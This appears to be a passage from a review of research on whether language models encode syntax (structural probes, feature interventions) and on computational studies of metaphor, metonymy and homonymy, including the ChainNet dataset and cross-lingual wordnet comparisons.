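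Later work has separated syntax from meaning in other ways. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the neurons that affect a model's performance on grammatical tasks, and finds that many of them are the same for ordinary English and Jabberwocky sentences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains a probe to distinguish ordinary sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe identifies ungrammatical sentences better than the model's own probabilities, which are more sensitive to plausibility.

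*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) returns to the structural probe with tighter controls, using English questions in which the question word and the subject of an embedded clause were always the same number of steps apart in the annotated tree. In all 13 models, the probe still predicted a greater distance between them when the embedded clause was finite (as in "that she left") than when it was an infinitive (as in "her to leave"). The pattern remained when the main verb was the same in both, so the verb's meaning could not explain it.

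### Larger models and the use of syntax

Structural probes also work on larger models, with some of the same weaknesses. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested them on BERT and two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes were far more accurate than baselines that used only word order or the untransformed embeddings, but they tended to link words that were close together. With three words between a subject and its verb, accuracy fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are big", the probes often linked the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys".

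Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that accuracy hardly depended on how predictable the words were. They took this to suggest that probes should cope better with nonsense than with long or deeply nested sentences. The finding is only indirect evidence against the 2021 result, because an unexpected word still has a meaning that a probe can use.

Even if a probe finds real syntax, the language model may not use it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found that probing results did not predict how well the models did on tests of specific grammatical rules. Manning, who co-invented the structural probe, co-wrote the paper.

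Showing that a model uses syntactic information requires intervening in the model. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". A reader may expect a comma next, with "the bill" as the object of "signed", or a verb such as "was", with "the bill" as the subject of a new clause. The researchers broke down the internal activity of a small model, Pythia-70m, into features, some of which responded to subjects or objects. When they strengthened the subject features, switched off the object features and adjusted those that mark the end of a clause, the model's preference changed from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. This is more direct evidence of syntax than a probe can provide, although the features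 they identified did not account for all of the model's behaviour, and some were unrelated to syntax.

Researchers still report UUAS from structural probes. Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, added a component to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B that supplies parse trees from a separate parser. They acknowledged that "encoding is not usage", so they also tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Accuracy rose from 78.58% to 83.12% for Qwen and from 79.95% to 84.61% for Llama. UUAS also rose, mainly in the lower and upper layers, which they presented as evidence of more syntactic structure inside the models. But they measured UUAS on ordinary sentences, where meaning can help the probe, and some of the increase may come from the trees they supplied.

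## Metaphor and the structure of word meanings

Homonymy occurs when unrelated meanings share one word form, and polysemy when a word's meanings are related. Polysemy arises mainly through metaphor and metonymy. Metaphor uses a word for one thing to describe another that resembles it, often only abstractly, as in the "death" of an empire. Metonymy extends a word to an associated thing of a different kind, as when "apple" refers to the tree instead of the fruit.

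Bond and Hall Maudslay illustrate these relations with the noun "tear". WordNet has four senses for it but no information about how they are related, which Hall Maudslay's ChainNet dataset adds:

| Sense of "tear" | Status in ChainNet |
|---|---|
| A drop of liquid from the eye | Prototype |
| A hole made by ripping | Prototype |
| The act of ripping | Metonymy, from the hole |
| A bout of heavy eating or drinking | Metaphor, from the hole |

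A prototype is a central sense from which others develop. The teardrop sense is not connected to the other three, so it is a homonym of them.

### Novel and conventional metaphors

In *Metaphorical Polysemy Detection* (2022), Hall Maudslay and Teufel contrasted a government that comes under "attack" from critics with one that "torpedoed" a housing bill. The first metaphor is conventional, and WordNet lists verbal criticism as a sense of "attack". The second extends the same comparison with war but is novel, and WordNet has no sense of "torpedo" for this use. Conventionality is a matter of degree, since a metaphor may be common in one region and unknown elsewhere.

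Conventional metaphors are useful to Hall Maudslay because dictionaries list them and because they form patterns. People attack an opponent's argument and defend their own, so the vocabulary of war keeps some of its structure when applied to debate. Linguists call such a pattern a conceptual metaphor. Languages also name new things by metaphor, as with the computer mouse, so a dictionary that labelled its metaphors would help researchers study how vocabularies change. WordNet's compilers chose whether to mention that a sense was metaphorical.

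### Early work on metaphor and ambiguity

Hall Maudslay's first paper on metaphor, *Metaphor Detection using Context and Concreteness* (2020), did not separate the two kinds. It describes a system that Hall Maudslay, Pimentel and colleagues built for a 2020 competition to label words in sentences as metaphorical or literal. Besides embeddings, the system used ratings of how concrete each word is, which are useful because metaphors often describe abstract things in concrete terms. According to the abstract, the system came fourth in both sub-tasks it entered and improved on the best results from the 2018 competition by an average of 8.0% F1.

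*Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context*, the 2020 study that measured ambiguity as entropy, also treated homonymy and polysemy alike. For the WordNet estimate, the researchers assumed that all of a word's senses were equally likely, so the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of senses, which gives 2 bits for "tear". For the BERT estimate, they took a million Wikipedia sentences in each language and measured how widely a word's contextual embeddings spread. They then trained a model to predict a hidden word from the rest of its sentence, and used the model's average uncertainty to measure how uninformative the context is.

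With the BERT estimate, the correlations between ambiguity and uncertainty in context ranged from −0.31 in Portuguese to −0.55 in Yoruba across the 18 languages. But BERT supplied the embeddings for both measures, which may have inflated the correlations. The WordNet estimate avoids this problem but gave much weaker correlations, between −0.07 and −0.14 in five of six languages and none in Finnish. Word frequency could explain some of the WordNet correlations, since common words are easier to predict and may have more senses in WordNet because they are easier to annotate. The researchers also warned that Wikipedia's writers may explain more than people do in ordinary speech, because they cannot rely on a shared situation.

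### Separating homonyms

To study how a word's related senses develop, researchers first have to set aside the unrelated ones. Earlier attempts to do this for WordNet grouped senses by similarity, but a metaphorical sense can be very unlike its source. The body of a guitar has so little in common with a human body that a program may wrongly classify the two senses as homonyms.

In *Homonymy Information for English WordNet*, Hall Maudslay and Teufel (2022) relied on word origins instead. The *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED) has separate entries for meanings with separate origins, such as the bank that holds money, from the Romance languages, and the bank of a river, from Old Norse. The researchers used a language model to compute an embedding of every definition, matched each WordNet definition to the closest OED definition of the same word, and assigned the WordNet sense to the OED entry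 that contained the match.

The method achieved an F1 score of 0.97 for choosing the right entry on 196 words that annotators had matched by hand, compared with 0.88 for a method that counts the words two definitions share. The first method was less reliable at finding the exact OED sense, with an F1 of 0.84, but identifying homonyms requires only the right entry.

The OED's information on word origins is incomplete, so Hall Maudslay and Teufel merged entries that might be related, and assumed that a word had no homonyms if any of its entries had an unknown origin. They preferred to miss some homonyms because wrongly separated senses would mislead research on polysemy. This left 297 homonymous words, compared with 961 using the OED's original entries. On these figures, between 1.5% and 4.8% of the words with several senses in WordNet are homonymous.

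### From words in sentences to senses in a dictionary

Hall Maudslay and Teufel argued in *Metaphorical Polysemy Detection* that the usual task of metaphor detection does not suit conventional metaphors. The standard English corpus for this task labels each word in a text as metaphorical or literal. Its annotators worked out what each word meant in its sentence, then checked whether it had a more basic meaning elsewhere, such as a more concrete or historically older one. They labelled the word metaphorical if its meaning in the sentence could be understood by comparison with the basic one.

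A program trained on this corpus has to learn both to identify which sense a word has in a sentence and to judge whether that sense is metaphorical. Identifying the sense, known as word sense disambiguation, is a hard problem in itself. Once the sense is clear, whether it is metaphorical should not change from one sentence to another.

To test this, Hall Maudslay and Teufel ran MelBERT, a leading metaphor detector, on a corpus in which every word already had its WordNet sense. MelBERT's labels were inconsistent for 31.8% of the senses that occurred more than once. For example, it labelled "adopted" as metaphorical when a principle was adopted but as literal when a government's feed grain programme was, although the sense was the same. The figure rose to 49.3% for senses that occurred at least 15 times, but a sense that occurs more often also has more chances to be labelled inconsistently.

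The researchers also objected that the corpus has no information about words' other senses. Most detectors represent a word's basic meaning with a static embedding, but this embedding mainly reflects the most frequent sense, which is often not the basic one.

Their alternative, metaphorical polysemy detection, labels senses in a dictionary. No training data existed for this. One corpus had metaphor labels and another had sense labels, but none had both. They therefore trained two models together, connected by the equation

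p(m | t) = Σ p(m | s) p(s | t).

Here t is a word in a particular sentence, m means that the word is metaphorical, and the sum runs over the word's senses s. The disambiguation model estimates p(s | t), and the new model estimates p(m | s). Suppose that in one sentence "adopted" has a probability of 0.8 of meaning "chose and followed" and 0.2 of meaning "took into the family". If the new model gives these senses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being metaphorical, the probability that "adopted" is metaphorical in this sentence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

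The researchers trained the disambiguation model on the corpus with sense labels, and both models on the corpus with metaphor labels. They then kept the disambiguation model fixed and continued to train the new one. The procedure has two weaknesses. It assumes that context affects only the choice of sense, and mistakes in disambiguation harm the new model.

For the main test, two native speakers labelled the senses of 98 words from the Master Metaphor List, a large collection of conventional metaphors. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). The researchers scored the model using F1, which depends on whether each sense has the right label, and ROC-AUC, which depends only on whether a word's metaphorical senses rank above its literal ones (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 a random one). Ranking helps with borderline cases such as an attack in football,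 which is more metaphorical than an attack with a knife but less so than an attack in a debate.

The baseline was MelBERT's average prediction over all the sentences that contained a given sense.

| Test words | ROC-AUC, new model | ROC-AUC, MelBERT | F1, new model | F1, MelBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master Metaphor List | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Words absent from the training data | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
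| Verbs from an earlier study | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

For each score, the table gives the better of the new model's two versions, and neither version achieved both 0.78 and 0.60. The comparison on unfamiliar words is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline had no sentences to average and so guessed.

Together, the two models can also label words in sentences as metaphorical or literal. On conventional metaphors they had an F1 of 0.659, compared with 0.626 for MelBERT. They depend on WordNet's senses, so they cannot represent new ones. When the test included novel metaphors, MelBERT scored 0.638 and the two models scored 0.631, but the difference was not significant.

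### ChainNet

*ChainNet* (Hall Maudslay, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) treats metaphor as a relation between two senses, because a single label for each sense does not work well when meanings develop in a chain. If sense B is a metaphorical extension of A, and C of B, then B is metaphorical compared with A but literal compared with C.

For each noun, annotators chose a prototype and linked every other sense to the sense it extends by metaphor or metonymy. They chose more than one prototype only if the word had homonyms. A prototype is usually the sense that comes to mind when people hear the word by itself. It also tends to be physical, close to human experience and older than the other senses. Another clue is that people can refer to it without adding a word. They say "I ate the apple" but "I watered the apple tree", so the fruit sense is the prototype.

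When a word's history conflicted with how people understand it today, annotators followed the modern understanding. Trains of camels came before railway trains, but most people now think of the railway first. The bridge of a ship got its name from an actual bridge across the deck of a paddle steamer. Few speakers notice this connection now, so ChainNet labels the two senses as homonyms.

Annotators also recorded how each metaphor changes the meaning. They listed features of the original sense by completing the phrase "This thing ...", then marked each feature as kept, lost or modified. Every metaphor needed either a modified feature or at least one kept and one lost. Two metaphors from the railway sense of "train" have different patterns:

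| Feature of a railway train | A train of disasters | The train of a bride's gown |
|---|---|---|
| Is a mode of transport | Lost | Lost |
| Is a series of carriages | Modified: is a series of consequences | Lost |
| Is pulled from the front | Lost | Kept |

If WordNet combined a literal and a metaphorical meaning in one sense, as with the "birth" of a child and of a new age, annotators could split it. They could also add a sense missing from a chain. They rarely did either, splitting 19 senses and adding 258 in the whole dataset.

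For ChainNet, three linguistics undergraduates annotated 6,500 nouns, which have 22,178 senses in total. The dataset contains 7,521 metaphor links and 6,116 metonymy links. It covers 94% of the eligible nouns with five to ten senses, but only 26% of those with two. Hall Maudslay, Teufel and colleagues excluded nouns with more than ten senses because the number of possible annotations grows so quickly, from 729 for a word with four senses, such as "tear", to about 794 billion for a word with ten. They also released simplified versions of the data that contain only metaphor, metonymy or homonymy.

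To measure consistency, the researchers compared annotators' work on the same 100 words and asked each annotator to annotate 100 words again after six weeks.

| Measure of agreement | Different annotators | Same annotator, six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Which senses are related (adjusted Rand index) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Label of each sense (kappa) | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Links between senses (UUAS) | 75% | 82% |

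The adjusted Rand index compares two ways of dividing items into groups and, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Annotators agreed well about which senses were related, but less well about how they were related. Many disagreements began with the choice of prototype. For words where annotators chose the same prototypes, kappa rose to 0.84 and agreement on links to 91%. Part of this rise is automatic, because the annotators already agree on some of the labels, and a word with two related senses has only one possible link. When annotators had linked a sense to the same other sense, kappa for the metaphor label was 0.79, compared with 0.51 overall, which more directly supports treating metaphor as a relation.

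Some disagreements between annotators had no right answer. Two saw no relation between the host of a party and the "host" of Holy Communion, but the third had learned at a Catholic school that the bread hosts the Holy Spirit, and recorded a metaphor.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also compared ChainNet with the 2022 homonymy data. The two grouped senses differently for 17% of words, and for 95% of those words only ChainNet had homonyms. The researchers suggested that a chain can break when a middle sense falls out of use, so that speakers no longer see how the remaining senses are related. But the 2022 method was designed to undercount homonyms, which probably explains some of the difference.

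ChainNet's definition of metaphor is also fairly broad. Bond and Hall Maudslay found 20 pairs of senses that ChainNet labels as metaphor but UniMet, a multilingual dataset, labels as metonymy. They attributed six to mistakes in UniMet and five to mistakes in ChainNet. The other nine were generalisations, such as "enamel" for any smooth, glossy coating, which ChainNet's guidelines count as metaphor.

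Extending the dataset automatically would be difficult. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained two baseline programs, and the one that was better at finding links identified 57% of them, compared with 41% for random guessing.

### Comparing languages

Bond and Hall Maudslay used ChainNet to investigate whether other languages share English metaphors and metonymies. The Italian word "capo", for example, can mean both a body part and a person in charge, like "head" in English. The researchers took translations from the Open Multilingual Wordnet, which links dictionaries in many languages to a common list of concepts.

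For two senses of an English word, let W₁ and W₂ be the sets of translations in another language. The researchers measured their overlap with the Jaccard index,

|W₁ ∩ W₂| / |W₁ ∪ W₂|,

which is the number of shared translations divided by the number of different translations in total. (The formula printed in the paper is upside down, but the description in words is correct.) In Portuguese, the fruit sense of "cherry" has the translations "ginja" and "cereja", and the colour has only "cereja". They share one word out of two, so the overlap is 1/2. The tree is "cerejeira", which has no overlap with the fruit even though the words are clearly related.

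The researchers averaged the overlaps for each type of link and divided by the average for all pairs of senses in that language, so a score of 1 is average. Across 31 wordnets, the mean was 0.78 for senses with no direct link, 1.39 for metaphor and 1.96 for metonymy. Metonymy scored higher than metaphor in every wordnet except the Galician one, where metonymy scored 1.55 and metaphor 2.13. Only 271 pairs had translations in Galician, so this exception may be due to sparse data.

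Bond and Hall Maudslay suggested that metonymy depends more on universal ways of thinking and metaphor more on culture. Languages can also inherit or borrow metaphors, so a metaphor they share may not have arisen independently in each.

Some wordnets began as translations of the English one, and a translator may have used one word for several senses that speakers would express with different words. This would also increase the overlap for unlinked senses, so it is more likely to hide the difference between the groups than to create it. The French wordnet, which is partly a translation, had by far the highest overall overlap, and its three scores were the closest together, at 0.94, 1.10 and 1.25.

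The results are weaker evidence about homonyms because the score of 0.78 for unlinked pairs also covers senses that are related through a third sense, such as "tear" meaning a binge and "tear" meaning the act of ripping.

### Metaphor in Japanese

Hall Maudslay returned to metaphors in sentences in work with Komiya. In preliminary experiments in 2025, the team found that GPT translated Japanese sentences containing metaphors into English well, but often failed to identify the key metaphorical word.

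Zhu and colleagues then applied their metaphor detector to a corpus of about 100 million words of written Japanese, of which experts had annotated only 347,094 by hand. To check the results, they sampled 500 words from the hand-annotated part that the detector had labelled as metaphorical but the annotators had not. A specialist judged 60.3% of them to be genuine, including some metonymies, and the rest to be errors. The check did not cover blogs, legal documents and other types of text that make up much of the larger corpus. The detector tended to miss conventional metaphors, whose figurative senses dictionaries already list.

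In 2026, Ganbat and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for conceptual metaphors behind the hand-annotated expressions. For a Japanese phrase that literally means "to be soaked in a feeling", the model classified "feeling" as an emotion, produced literal uses of the verb, such as soaking in a bath or in water, and arrived at the metaphor "emotion is water". The more productive of their two methods recovered 72 or 76 of the 255 conceptual metaphors in a reference book, depending on which of two annotators judged the results. But only about 24% of the matches it proposed between expressions and conceptual metaphors were acceptable. In one case, it connected "top-class" research with the metaphor "theory is a building", because restaurants and museums can also be top-class.
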